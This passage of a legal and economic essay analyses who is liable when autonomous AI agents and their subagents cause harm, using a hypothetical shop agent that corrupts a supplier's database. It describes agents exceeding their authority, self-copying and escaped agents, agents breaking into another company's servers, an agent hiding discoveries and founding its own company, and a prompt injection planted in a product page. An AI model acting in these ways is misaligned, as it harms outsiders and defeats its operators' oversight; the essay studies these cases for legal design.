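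To sort such cases, a court would read the agent's log and ask four questions about the harmful step:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary without anyone's confirmation, for example by being irreversible or affecting outsiders?

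The second question distinguishes joint planning from drift. The fourth triggers a duty to ask the user first, and a developer who left out that safeguard may be liable.

These questions are more precise than anything in the older law of frolics, but they depend on the agent's own account of why it acted. Kolt warns that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually works. With 156 agents, the court would also have to follow the chain through several logs, and Yao accepts that delegation between agents will complicate the evidence. Yao would hold missing or tampered records against whoever controlled the logging. That could be the shop owner, because the agent runs on computers she rents.

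A more basic problem with treating drift as a frolic is that a human employee who goes on a frolic still owes the damages, whereas software can't owe anything, so Yao has to bring in the developer. Yao's model case, based on complaints against the chatbot company Character Technologies, is a companion chatbot that drifts towards encouraging a vulnerable user to harm themselves. The user in that case is the victim and obviously shouldn't pay. When the victim is a stranger, it is much less obvious why the user should escape liability, since she brought the agent into the stranger's life.

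Lior reaches the better result for the supplier, but partly by assuming that AI agents are perfectly loyal. That assumption is doubtful, because Kolt finds limited but growing evidence that they pursue something like interests of their own. A rule shouldn't depend on it. It is enough that the principal chose to use the agent and that there is no other helper who could pay.

### Limits that work at every level

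Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to use agency law to discipline software at all. They use it to identify problems, such as agents exceeding their authority, and then look for technical solutions. Their main solution is the API, an interface through which one program can have another carry out particular actions. An agent cannot buy blueberries from a store unless the store's own software accepts the order. Software therefore has little room to exceed a limit that another program enforces, unlike an employee, who can ignore an instruction to stay within her authority.

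Technical limits suit the tree of subagents because they work as well in the third round as in the first, even though legal responsibility becomes harder to trace with each round. For example, a login limited to placing orders would have kept all 156 agents from using it to alter the supplier's records.

This approach depends on someone setting the right limits, though, and in 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got through gaps that experts had left open. It also leaves open who pays after an accident, a question Desai and Riedl raise but don't settle. If anything, their reasoning suggests that the supplier is partly to blame, because it issued an ordering login that could change records.

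Desai and Riedl also want developers to train agents in the duty of loyalty that human agents owe their principals. This would protect the shop owner, but the supplier is an outsider. A subagent trying to lower the shop's costs is arguably being loyal when it lowers the supplier's prices. Desai and Riedl themselves criticise Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals and neglecting third parties. Kolt does argue that agents should serve wider interests than the user's, but leaves open how to weigh them.

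### Three versions of the accident

In the first version, a subagent sees that the supplier is charging more than it once quoted. It gives itself the task of correcting the prices in the supplier's records and garbles the database. In the second, a subagent reading the price list notices spelling mistakes in the product descriptions and starts to rewrite them, which saves the shop nothing and does the same damage. In the third, the main agent pays another firm a few dollars to use its negotiating agent and passes on the shop's login, and the other firm's agent ruins the records.

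The table applies each test to these facts.

| Test | Corrected prices | Rewrote descriptions | Another firm's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies: same liability as for a human helper | Shop owner, unless national law excuses her | Uncertain, since a human might be on a frolic | The other firm; also the shop owner if passing on the login was careless |
| Lior: involvement and power to supervise | Shop owner, perhaps with a software supplier | The same | The other firm, perhaps with the shop owner |
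| Yao: the chain in the log | Whoever failed to build in an approval step | The developer alone | Whoever let the other firm's agent act without approval |
| Kolt: power to prevent and means to pay | Probably the software maker or model provider | The same | Probably the other firm |

Under Yao's approach, the price correction in the first version is joint planning because it traces clearly back to "keep stock cheap", so the shop owner is not automatically liable as the user. But she is also the deployer, and Yao would hold a deployer responsible for giving an agent dangerous abilities without approval steps. If the software offered such steps and she switched them off, she is liable as the deployer. If she had subscribed to a finished purchasing service instead, the claim would be against the company selling it.

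The choice of theory matters most to the supplier in the second version, where the subagent had been correcting spelling instead of prices. Under Lior's test the supplier can still recover from the shop owner, but under Yao's it has to sue the developer for a defective product. Yao writes about American law. In Europe that claim would fail and the supplier would lose $100,000, because the product liability rules exclude data used for professional purposes.

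When the negotiating agent belongs to another firm, there is a second company to sue. The agent resembles a contractor's employee, and its own firm can supervise and redirect it. The Restatement recognises that it can be unclear whether an intermediary is a subagent, an agent of several principals or only a service provider. The other firm's agent may also serve conflicting interests, since its owner earns money from each job and might prefer a quick deal to a careful one.

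The shop owner may still be liable. A human buyer who gave the shop's login to a stranger would probably be careless, and the owner would be liable for that carelessness under ordinary vicarious liability. If the law treated her agent the same way, the supplier could claim against her for handing over the login and against the other firm for the damage.

Proof is harder because both firms' agents used the same login, so the supplier's access log may not show which agent gave the damaging command. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed a rule for this situation. If firms cooperate to provide parts of one "commercial and technological unit", and the victim can show that some part caused the harm in a way that triggers liability but not which part, the firms would all be liable for the whole loss. To decide whether the parts form such a unit, courts would consider whether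 the firms market them together, how far they depend on each other technically, and how specific or exclusive the combination is.

A negotiating agent that comes built into the shop's agent software could well meet that test, at least between the two companies that supply them. An agent hired once through an open marketplace probably would not, because the shop and the other firm don't market anything together and either could have dealt with someone else. The supplier would then have to get the logs from both and work out which agent sent the command.

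## Finding who could have prevented the harm at least cost

The supplier has so far looked for a defendant by asking who started the agent, who directs it and whose helper it is. Economists instead ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. For the shop's agent, that may be a firm that has never heard of the supplier.

### Learned Hand's barge

The best-known economic test of carelessness comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. In January 1944 the barge Anna C was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug checked its lines carelessly, and it broke loose with five other barges. The Anna C drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before,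 so nobody on board noticed the leak and the barge sank.

Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty to take precautions depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who doesn't take them is careless if B is less than P times L. P and L vary with the circumstances. For example, an unattended barge is more dangerous in a storm or a crowded harbour. Hand added that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", but held that in a busy wartime harbour the owner should have had someone aboard during the working day.

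The barge's owner was one of the victims in this case. It could recover the full cost of the collision, because the attendant could not have prevented it, but only two thirds of the cost of the sinking. Hand's test can therefore also count against a victim such as the supplier, if it could cheaply have protected its own database.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists usually compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents, rather than with the total expected harm, P times L.

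### What each party can do

Several parties could have made the shop's agent safer, at different times.

| Party | Before launch | While the agent runs | Once harm has begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop owner | Get a login that can only place orders; set a spending limit; decide whether to use an agent at all | Read a daily summary; respond to alerts | Stop the program; warn the supplier |
| Maker of the agent software | Build in approval steps and a limit on subagents | Keep logs; send alerts about unusual actions | Provide one switch that stops every subagent |
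| Model provider | Train the model to ask before it changes other people's records | Look for suspicious requests | Block the account |
| Host | Set a spending cap and an expiry date for the machine | Flag a sudden jump in activity | Shut the machine down |
| Supplier | Issue narrow logins; keep backups | Watch for unusual edits | Cancel the login; restore the records |

Most of the steps in the first column work even if nobody notices a problem, while many of those in the last two columns depend on somebody noticing in time. For example, if the host's machine had expired after two weeks unless the owner renewed it, the agent might not have been running when the database was damaged in the third week. The accident would have happened as it did only if she had renewed the machine without thinking.

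Expiry dates and caps are crude, though. They stop useful agents as readily as harmful ones, and a subagent can wipe a database within hours, for a few cents, before it reaches either limit.

### A worked example

Suppose the shop's agent has a 1% chance each year of doing $100,000 of damage. The expected harm is 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000 a year.

In this example with invented figures, the owner could pay someone $3,000 a year to watch the agent, which would cut the risk by 60%. The host could add a spending cap and an expiry date for $50, which would halve the risk. The model provider could train the model to be more careful with other firms' records for $100 per customer, which would cut the risk by 30%. If the reductions are independent, the host's and provider's measures together would leave 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of the original risk.

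| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Expected harm that remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Owner | $3,000 | $400 | $3,400 |
| Provider | $100 | $700 | $800 |
| Host | $50 | $500 | $550 |
| Host and provider | $150 | $350 | $500 |
| All three | $3,150 | $140 | $3,290 |

Watching prevents more harm than any other single step, but it isn't worth the money here because it costs $5 for each dollar of harm prevented, while the host's step costs 10 cents. Watching would be worth $3,000 only if the expected harm were above $5,000 a year, for example if the agent had more than a 5% chance of doing the same damage. If the host and provider had already acted, the expected harm would have to be above about $14,300 a year.

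By Hand's test, the owner is not careless if she doesn't watch. The host and the provider would be careless to do nothing, but only if the law gives them a duty towards the supplier. If the supplier can sue only the owner, and only for failing to watch carefully, it bears the $100,000 itself.

The value of one party's precaution also depends on what the others have done. The provider's training prevents $300 of expected harm by itself, but only $150 if the host has already imposed its cap. If the training cost $200, it would be worthwhile only without the cap. A court therefore needs to know what the host did before it can judge the provider's conduct.

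The host's $50 is probably the least reliable figure. It depends on the host knowing which of its machines run agents, when many of its customers may be running websites. If one customer in 100 runs an agent and the host has to cap all of them, it spends $5,000 to prevent $500 of harm, and it may take down a customer's website when traffic is high. The figure is more plausible if customers tick a box to say that they are running an agent, which means the cheapest precaution depends partly on the agent's owner.

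She also has better options than watching. She might be able to get an order-only login by phoning the supplier, which would perhaps take $20 of her time and remove most of the risk. That would make her the cheapest cost avoider, even though her cost in the table is the highest.

### Who should do the calculation

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the cheapest cost avoider a central idea in the economics of accidents. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), he and Jon Hirschoff proposed a test that is easier for courts to apply. A court would identify the person in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. It would hold that person strictly liable instead of making the comparison itself.

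Calabresi and Hirschoff note that their test involves the same practical considerations that led another scholar, Franklin, to conclude that hospitals and blood banks should be strictly liable for hepatitis from transfusions. A blood bank is far better placed than a patient to work out how much donor screening is worth paying for.

The party that could have prevented the harm at least cost need not be the one with the cheapest precaution, because it must also be able to judge the risk. The host can add an expiry date for $50, but it knows little about what agents do with its computers. The owner knows which logins she has handed over, but she cannot tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. The model provider can test its model and see how it behaves for thousands of customers, so it is probably best placed to estimate the risk. It could then train the model to reduce that risk and require customers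 to set an expiry date.

The economist Mario Rizzo doubted that courts could find the cheaper cost avoider. *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of his argument, says that technology changes too fast and that social cost has no objective measure. Rizzo preferred to hold people strictly liable for the harm they cause, however reasonably they behaved. His criticism is fair, and the invented figures above show how much a court would have to know. But his alternative doesn't help much with AI agents, because the owner, the software maker, the provider and the host all contributed to the accident, and somebody still has to choose between them.

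### What liability does to the owner's decisions

Suppose the law makes the shop owner strictly liable and she has enough money to pay. She expects to pay $1,000 a year in damages. Watching the agent would cost her $3,000 and save her $600 in damages, so she doesn't watch it.

That is the right decision given the costs. Strict liability still compensates the supplier and gives the owner a reason to look for cheaper precautions, such as the host's cap.

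It also affects how many agents she runs, just as it affects how much car keepers drive. The economist Steven Shavell set out the general argument in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

Suppose the owner is considering a second agent to hunt for flash sales. It would earn her $700 a year and add $1,000 of expected harm. If she is liable only for carelessness, she starts it, because failing to watch it wouldn't count as careless. If she is strictly liable, she doesn't, because the expected damages exceed her earnings. But if the host offers its cap, she would pay $50 for the cap and $500 in expected damages, so the agent is worth running.

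This effect may matter more for agents than for cars. A shop will buy only so many cars, because each one costs thousands of dollars and needs a driver. Running another agent may cost a few dollars a day, and it can start others without a person's approval.

Strict liability can also discourage an activity too much. Buiten and colleagues point out that people who pay for all the harm from an AI system may not receive all of its benefits. If a self-driving car makes the roads safer for everyone, its owner pays for the accidents it causes but gets nothing for those it prevents. This argument is good for some medical and transport systems but much weaker for the shop's agent, because most of the benefit of cheap coffee goes to the shop and its customers.

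### An owner who cannot pay

Liability deters an owner less if she is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay the damages she would owe. Shavell showed that such people take too little care and do too much of a risky activity, because they can't lose more than they have.

Suppose the shop owner has only $5,000. Her expected liability is then 1% of $5,000, or $50 a year, although the expected harm is still $1,000. The host's cap costs $50 but would save her only $25, so she would not buy it. She would need more than $10,000 in assets for the cap to be worth buying, and about $67,000 for the provider's $100 training to be worth buying as well.

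She would also run an agent that earned her only $60 a year, even though its expected cost to other people was nearly $1,000. Making her liable is better than nothing for the supplier, who may recover $5,000, but it hardly changes what she does.

Buiten and colleagues worry about start-ups going bankrupt and leaving their victims to bear the loss. A larger business could create the same risk by running its agents through a subsidiary with few assets. Compulsory insurance would help the victims, but Buiten and colleagues think it can weaken the incentive to prevent harm.

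### Contracts and prices

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain at no cost will find the cheapest arrangement themselves. Many economists conclude that, in such cases, it may not matter much whom the law makes liable.

Suppose the owner is liable and can pay. The host's cap reduces her expected damages by $500 and costs the host $50, so both gain if she buys it at any price in between. Once she has the cap, she would pay the provider up to $150 for training that costs $100. If the law made the provider liable instead, the provider would train the model and offer a discount to customers who capped their agents. The total cost is $500 either way, and no court has to identify the cheapest cost avoider.

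In practice, however, bargaining costs money. The deal with the provider creates a gain of only $50, which is less than an hour of a lawyer's time would cost. The owner also can't buy training for her agent alone. Her $100 might be her share of a $10 million programme that covers 100,000 customers. Each customer would get the safer model for nothing if the others paid for it, so each has a reason not to pay.

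Standard terms are another obstacle. A small customer usually accepts a host's or provider's terms with one click and has nobody to negotiate with. If the terms exclude liability for what agents do and offer no expiry date, she can look for another host, but she is more likely to compare hosts on price than on these terms.

Parties who don't know each other can't agree on precautions before an accident. If the shop's agent hires an agent from a firm the owner has never heard of, she has no chance to arrange precautions with that firm. The supplier at least has a contract with the shop and could forbid its customers from giving agents a login that changes records. Scott Shambaugh couldn't negotiate anything before the agent MJ Rathbun attacked him, because he didn't know that the agent or its operator existed.

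A judgment-proof owner has no reason to bargain even if it is free, since the supplier bears most of the loss.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, raises two more doubts about relying on Coase. Experiments have not adequately confirmed the theory, and AI systems are hard to predict, so the parties may not know what they are bargaining over. The cap is worth $500 to a solvent owner if the risk is 1% but $50 if it is 0.1%, so an owner who can't tell which is right doesn't know what to offer.

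### Splitting the damages

A court that cannot tell who should have acted might divide the damages equally. Buiten and colleagues show that the parties can then skip worthwhile precautions, because each pays the full cost of its own precaution but receives only part of the saving.

Suppose the host and the provider each pay for half of the harm. The cap still saves the host more than it costs. Once the cap is in place, the provider's training would prevent $150 of expected harm but save the provider only $75. Because the training costs $100, the provider won't do it, and the total cost stays at $550 instead of falling to $500.

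Splitting liability causes a different problem when precautions work only in combination. For example, alerts help only if the host sends them and the owner reads them, so each may do nothing because they expect the other to do nothing. Buiten and colleagues suggest that courts could avoid this by letting each party prove what it did and making a party without proof pay everything. That would give everyone in the chain a strong reason to keep logs.

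They also describe a way of charging careless parties only for the risk they added. Suppose the host set its cap but the provider skipped the training, which raised the yearly risk from 0.35% to 0.5%. The omission accounts for 30% of the risk, so the provider would owe $30,000 after an accident. Its expected yearly bill is 0.5% of $30,000, or $150, which is enough to make it spend $100 on training.

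The method gives the provider the right incentive while making it pay less than a third of the full damages. But the supplier would have to bear the other $70,000, and the court would have to know both percentages. Buiten and colleagues accept that courts often will not know them, so they prefer strict liability where failures are rare and affect many people at once.

### Three accounts of who controls the risk

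*Liability for AI* (Zech, 2021) argues that liability should follow control of the risk. A person has this control if they help to cause the risk, know about it and can change their behaviour to reduce it. Automation moves control from the user to the producer. When a system learns from data, some of the programmer's control passes to whoever trains it, possibly a separate firm. The end user can influence the risk only by deciding whether to use the system, and avoiding it becomes harder as more of life depends on software.

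Like Wagner, Zech would therefore place liability mainly on producers. Liability for high-risk systems would be strict, and operators would share it only if running digital systems was their main business, so a shopkeeper would be exempt. Zech describes the strict liability of German car owners as mainly a way to spread losses rather than prevent accidents. If that is right, the law on cars is weaker support than it seems for the idea that keepers pay because they are in control.

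Buiten and colleagues agree that control is moving towards producers but think operators keep more of it. The producer designs the safety features and controls, while the operator chooses where to use the system and can observe it there. If producers had to pay for all harm, owners would bear too little of the risk they impose on others. Even so, they would consider strict liability for operators only in particular sectors or uses. Elsewhere, they would make it easier for victims to prove their case.

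Buiten and colleagues would also link the operator's duties to what the producer promises. If a firm sells an agent as fully autonomous, its customer may rely on that and need only use and maintain it properly. They suggest "autonomy labels", similar to the energy labels on fridges, to tell buyers how much supervision a system needs. An owner whose agent was labelled "check daily" would struggle to defend leaving it unchecked for three weeks. But producers would be tempted to print "check daily" on everything, and Buiten and colleagues expect them to avoid calling their products fully autonomous.

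Herbosch wants victims who never chose to deal with an AI agent to have a claim against both its developer and its deployer. The developer would normally be strictly liable, unless the deployer had knowingly and voluntarily taken the risk, or much of the system's benefit went to other people. The deployer would be liable if she was careless, and she would owe more care the better she understood the agent. If nobody can supervise the agent, Herbosch would consider whether she was careless in deciding to use it and to keep using it.

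Herbosch sees a weakness in using Hand's test for deployers. The test never requires a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents, so a deployer who would find supervision expensive, such as the shop owner, owes little of it. Strict liability would not make her watch the agent either, but it would affect whether she ran it and which cheaper precautions she bought. That effect seems to be the best reason for imposing strict liability on deployers.

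In all three accounts, the user at least chooses whether to use the system. The accounts differ on how much responsibility should come with that choice. Zech's view, like Wagner's objection, fits a shopkeeper who subscribes to a finished purchasing service, while the view of Buiten and colleagues better fits the owner in the example. In *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, Li, Faure and Havu (2022) think the liability of frontend operators has to match their degree of control and that this can only be settled sector by sector. That is sensible, though a general-purpose agent may work in several sectors.

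The accounts mostly divide responsibility between producers and users, so a firm that rents out computers has no obvious place. Herbosch, for example, treats the developer and the other suppliers as one party for simplicity, which would hide the cheapest precaution in the worked example.

### Where control and prevention lead to different people

The control test and the prevention test identify the same person when whoever runs the agent could also easily make it safer. MJ Rathbun's operator could have answered the agent's questions or shut it down after the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic could have read their own logs sooner. The tests also agree on a shop owner who knows that a login can delete records and could easily get a narrower one. In these cases it makes little practical difference which test a court applies.

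The operator and the person who could have prevented the harm at least cost are different people when the operator's only remaining precaution is expensive. In the worked example, the shop owner is the operator, but the host has the cheapest precaution. If only operators are liable, the host has no reason to spend $50 on it unless a customer pays. A solvent owner would pay if the host offered the service, but an owner with $5,000 would not.

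The provider of a rented model can qualify under both tests. A developer that publishes a model for free is not an operator, but it could have trained the model better before release, perhaps more cheaply than thousands of users could protect themselves.

The prevention test can even single out the victim, which the control test for operators never does. If the supplier changed its trade logins so they could only place orders, it would protect itself against all its customers' agents at once. That might cost less per customer than anything the host could do. The supplier might then have to bear part of its own loss, like the owner of the Anna C.

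These differences matter most when the operator stops paying attention. The shop owner's supervision ends if she forgets about the agent, sells the business or dies, but the expiry date on the host's machine still works.

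## Deciding when control has been lost, given up or taken over

A deployer can lose control of an agent if it copies itself to a machine she cannot reach, if an outsider seizes it, or if she closes her business and forgets that the agent is still running. In each case, someone once had control, but it is no longer obvious who does. Older law has long dealt with this problem in cases of escaped horses and stolen cars.

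### Escaped animals and escaped agents

Under section 6 of the *Animals Act 1971*, which applies in England and Wales, the keeper of an animal is anyone who owns or possesses it. A person who stops owning or possessing the animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one. The *Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976*, a licensing law, has a nearly identical rule based on possession alone.

The owner of a dog that slips its lead still owns the dog, so he would be its keeper even without the last-keeper rule. The rule matters for animals that stop being anyone's property. In American law, a captured wild animal that stays at large for too long counts as wild again, and its captor no longer owns it (Fagan, 2026, *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*). Without a last-keeper rule, a man whose wolf escaped could stop being liable just as the wolf became most dangerous.

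The 1971 Act contains no reasons for the rule, but the best justification is probably that the last keeper brought the animal into the neighbourhood and was the last person able to keep it in. Present control can't be the justification, because the rule only matters once the keeper no longer has control. If liability ended when the animal escaped, keepers would have less reason to mend their fences, and a keeper who no longer wanted a wolf could avoid liability by letting it out. The rule also leaves the victim with somebody to sue.

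Identifying the keeper doesn't settle whether the keeper owes anything. The keeper of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is liable with few exceptions. The keeper of any other animal is liable only if the harm was of a kind that was likely, or likely to be severe if it happened, it came from a characteristic that is unusual for the species or appears only in particular circumstances, and the keeper knew about that characteristic. Tozers' *Liability For Escaping Animals*, a law firm's guide, describes a 2003 case in which the House of Lords held the owner of an escaped horse liable for a serious road accident, and a case a few years later in which the Court of Appeal held that the owner of a cow was not liable for a driver's death.

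A legislature that copied these rules would have to decide which agents to treat like tigers and which to treat like cows. If it treated the shop's purchasing agent like a cow, the agent's owner might owe nothing unless she knew that the agent tended to rewrite other people's records.

The last-keeper rule carries over easily to an agent that escapes. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they ran their code on another company's servers for days before OpenAI knew. Under the rule, OpenAI would have remained their keeper throughout.

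### Orphan AI and its Parent

Fagan, a law professor, imagines an agent that leaves its owner and then makes money. A company called Parent, Inc. builds Orphan AI to find gaps between existing patents, draft inventions that fill them and sell licences. Parent also gives it a general instruction to generate profit. Without Parent's knowledge, Orphan AI sets up its own company, Orphan, Inc., and sells medical software based on discoveries it never passed on to Parent. Current American law probably wouldn't allow a company with no people behind it, so Fagan assumes the law has changed.

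Parent is liable for what Orphan AI does until Orphan AI founds the company, whether a court sees Orphan AI as a tool or as Parent's agent. Founding the company breaks Parent's chain of control, and Parent may have been unable to foresee this or prevent it by careful programming. Fagan thinks the law could still hold Parent strictly liable.

Fagan would also give Parent the profits. Under a doctrine called accession, the owner of one thing acquires another that is closely connected to it, as the owner of a cow acquires her calf. Companies would invest less in building such systems if they lost whatever the systems produced. A right to the profits also strengthens the case for liability, since it would be hard for a company to claim its runaway agent's earnings while denying responsibility for the damage the agent causes.

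None of this helps if nobody can trace the agent to Parent. Fagan would then usually give ownership of it to whoever first takes control by gaining decrypted access, much as the law gives a wild elk to the hunter who catches it. An agent on a private server that only one firm uses would instead belong to that firm. If capturing an agent cost more than it was worth, governments or charities could offer a bounty. Fagan sees no advantage in making the government the owner by default, because it would still have to catch the agent.

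Fagan's proposal mainly addresses untaxed income and neglected property, and it does less for victims. Someone who captures the shop's lost agent can pay for harm it does afterwards, but the supplier has already lost its $100,000. If the finder also had to pay for past harm, few people would look for lost agents.

English law protects the finder of an animal better. A person who takes in a stray to prevent damage or return it to its owner does not become its keeper merely by doing so. A landowner who detains a stray horse must tell the police within 24 hours. If nobody entitled to the horse claims it within 96 hours, not counting weekends and holidays, the landowner becomes its owner and may sell it or have it destroyed. A security company that traps a runaway agent would need similar protection. It might also need an exception from hacking laws, which Fagan notes could otherwise prohibit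 the capture.

### Stolen cars and hijacked agents

Under section 7 of Germany's *Road Traffic Act*, someone who uses a vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and permission is liable instead of the keeper. The keeper is also liable if his own fault made the unauthorised use possible, for example because he left the key in the ignition. The user does not replace the keeper if the keeper employed him to operate the vehicle or had let him have it, so a keeper remains liable when his chauffeur takes the car for a private trip.

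This provision contains no reasons either, but it fits the test of benefit and control. A thief uses the car and decides where it goes, and the keeper can no longer do either. Holding careless keepers liable too gives people a reason to lock their cars and gives the victim a second person to sue if the thief has disappeared or has no money.

English animal law is stricter towards the victim of a theft. Someone who steals a dog becomes a keeper because he possesses it, but the owner also remains a keeper because he still owns it, even if he had locked the kennel securely.

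The German rule would fit a case in which an outsider steals the password to the shop owner's agent software, locks her out and sends the agent to raid the supplier. The thief would be liable, and so would the owner if she had used an easily guessed password. If she had taken proper care, the supplier could sue only the thief. That would leave the supplier in a weak position, because the thief may be in another country and may never be identified.

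Other hijackings look less like theft. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a product page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Suppose a rival shop plants a line telling purchasing agents to "correct" this supplier's records. The owner's agent obeys and then goes back to buying her coffee. The rival has misdirected the agent but never had the use of it the way a thief has the use of a stolen car. The rival should be liable for its own deliberate act, but that is a poor reason to release the owner from a keeper's liability, since the agent was working for her the whole time.

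She might still say that she did nothing careless. She can't retrain a model that is easily fooled by hidden text, but she can restrict what it reads and what its logins allow. Letting an agent read any web page while it holds a login that can alter records is comparable to leaving the key in a car. If she has taken those precautions, a fault claim is more likely to succeed against the model provider or the maker of the agent software.

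The theft rule also has an exception for people who received the car from its keeper. If the shop's agent hires another firm's negotiating agent and gives it the supplier's login, the other firm has not stolen anything. A court that treated the shop agent's decision as the owner's would not let her rely on the theft rule. She also could not rely on it if her agent escaped her control by itself, because the rule applies only when another person takes the keeper's place.

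Courts would have to be careful with the defence that somebody hijacked the agent, since it is easy to claim and the supplier's access log can't disprove it. A court would need to see what the agent had read just before it acted.

### Code that nobody can switch off

In one American case, a court found that nobody had control. The case concerned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on Ethereum, a public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions that many independent computers maintain. The programs, called smart contracts, run automatically whenever somebody uses them. A user who wants to hide the source of a payment deposits, say, 100 coins in a shared pool and receives a password, then later uses it to withdraw 100 coins to a different address. If thousands of people use the pool, it is very hard to match deposits with withdrawals.

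At first, Tornado Cash's developers could change its pool contracts. In 2020 they held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that permanently removed this power, leaving at least twenty contracts unchangeable. Two years later the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen money through it. Six users sued. The main sanctions statute allows the government to block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so the Treasury had to show that the contracts were property.

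The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* in November 2024 that the unchangeable contracts were not property. Judge Willett explained that property must be capable of being owned, and that ownership requires at least "some dominion" over the thing. Nobody could alter these contracts, delete them or exclude anyone from using them. Even the sanctions did not stop the North Koreans from withdrawing their money. Willett rejected the lower court's comparison of the contracts to a vending machine, because a vending machine's owner can restock, move or unplug it.

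The Treasury's other arguments failed for related reasons. The programs were not contracts in the legal sense, because nobody was on the other side to make an agreement. They were not services either, because they involved no human effort and were more like tools for providing a service.

An AI agent is much more like the vending machine than like a smart contract. A smart contract stays available because a network of computers keeps a copy, and its users pay a fee each time they run it. The shop's agent needs a rented machine and a model, so it stops if nobody pays the bills. The host or the model provider can also shut it down, even if its deployer no longer can.

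An agent that earned its own money, used a downloaded model and copied itself to machines around the world would be closer to Tornado Cash. Perhaps no single person could stop all the copies. But each copy would run on somebody's computer, and the owner could switch it off once they knew it was there.

The ruling also decides less about liability than it might seem to, because it concerns the meaning of "property" in a sanctions statute. Under the last-keeper rule, somebody can still be liable for a thing that nobody owns. Giving up control did not end the developers' own legal troubles either. Willett notes that American prosecutors had charged two of them with money laundering and that Dutch authorities had arrested a third.

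Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) describes the distinction between changeable and unchangeable contracts as critical. The distinction gives developers a reason to give up control, because the government may be able to treat a contract as property only if the developer has kept an off switch. The court accepted that its decision had real drawbacks and left them to Congress. If liability law drew the same line, the shop owner could protect herself by deleting her passwords. The last-keeper rule removes that incentive, because she stays liable after giving up control until somebody else takes over.

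### Making the agent itself a legal person

Holding the last keeper responsible doesn't help a victim who can't find that person. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, treat this as a reason to consider giving some agents a legal status of their own. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone when there is no responsible person to find.

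They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an agent might be able to make contracts and pay damages without being able to vote. They do not argue that such an agent is conscious or deserves rights. They first consider requiring every agent to have a human or corporate owner or guardian, but they expect this to fail in the cases that worry them, because owners die, guardians disappear and people hide behind anonymous companies. They conclude that the law will need a default status for the agent itself.

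Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software, on the model of the arrest of ships. A shipowner may be abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so maritime law lets a claimant bring a claim against the ship itself. If the owner does not appear and pay, the court can have the ship or its cargo sold.

An obvious objection is that a legal person without assets shields people from liability and compensates no one. A court can seize a ship, which is worth a lot of money and can't be copied. The shop's agent might have only $300 of unused credit with its model provider and software that anyone can download, so that is all the supplier could collect on a $100,000 judgment against it. Leibo and colleagues propose suing the agent only when no human can be identified, but people can bring about that condition, and anyone who stood to lose from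 a claim would have a good reason to make the agent look ownerless.

They recognise much of this problem. They propose that agents have registered capital or insurance, modelled on the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave owner could set aside for a slave's business and that limited the owner's liability. They also warn that a sanctioned agent could clone itself and get new credentials, much as a dishonest trader closes one company and opens another. To prevent this, they want the firms that supply models to refuse service to agents without valid credentials. Fagan is more doubtful, because an agent with legal personality could hide its income and liabilities in untraceable agents of its own, just as a human owner could.

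*The Agent Economy* (2026) describes how an agent could deposit cryptocurrency as a stake to pay for any damage. An agent with a bad reputation would have to deposit more. The shop's agent would need a stake of $100,000 to cover the supplier's loss. If that money could otherwise earn 5%, tying it up costs $5,000 a year, while the agent saves the owner only $6,000. *The Agent Economy* recommends relying on the agent's human sponsor at first and moving towards insurance and stakes later.

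Both proposals depend on money that someone must provide before the accident. A deployer could put up the same capital or buy the same insurance in her own name, without making the agent a legal person. Legal status would still give a court a defendant to name when it froze an ownerless agent's account, but the court might get the same result by ordering the host or the bank to act.

*Law at the Speed of AI* also leaves open whether the law should recognise such agents. Its own scheme would cut off an agent that had lost its principal once the agent's credentials expired or it failed to check in.

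### After the shop closes

Most ownerless agents will probably be more ordinary than one that earns enough to pay for itself. Suppose the shop owner closes down in March. She ends the lease and sells the shelves but forgets about the agent. It has $600 of prepaid credit and costs $120 a month to run, so it can keep running for five months. In June, a subagent that is still trying to lower the price of coffee corrupts the supplier's database.

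Under a last-keeper rule, she is still the operator, because she was the agent's keeper on the day she closed the shop and nobody has taken over since. She could argue that she gets no benefit from the agent, since there is no shop to deliver to, and that she hasn't given it an instruction for months, but neither point changes the result under this rule.

That seems fair, because she could have stopped the agent in a few minutes. At the earlier example's $1,000 of expected harm a year, leaving it on for five months costs other people about $420 on average. She was therefore also careless, so the supplier might not need a special rule to recover money from her.

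The last-keeper rule makes more difference if she did everything right. Perhaps she pressed stop in March, but one subagent had already copied itself to another rented machine. She might owe nothing under fault liability, but she would remain liable for the copy under the last-keeper rule.

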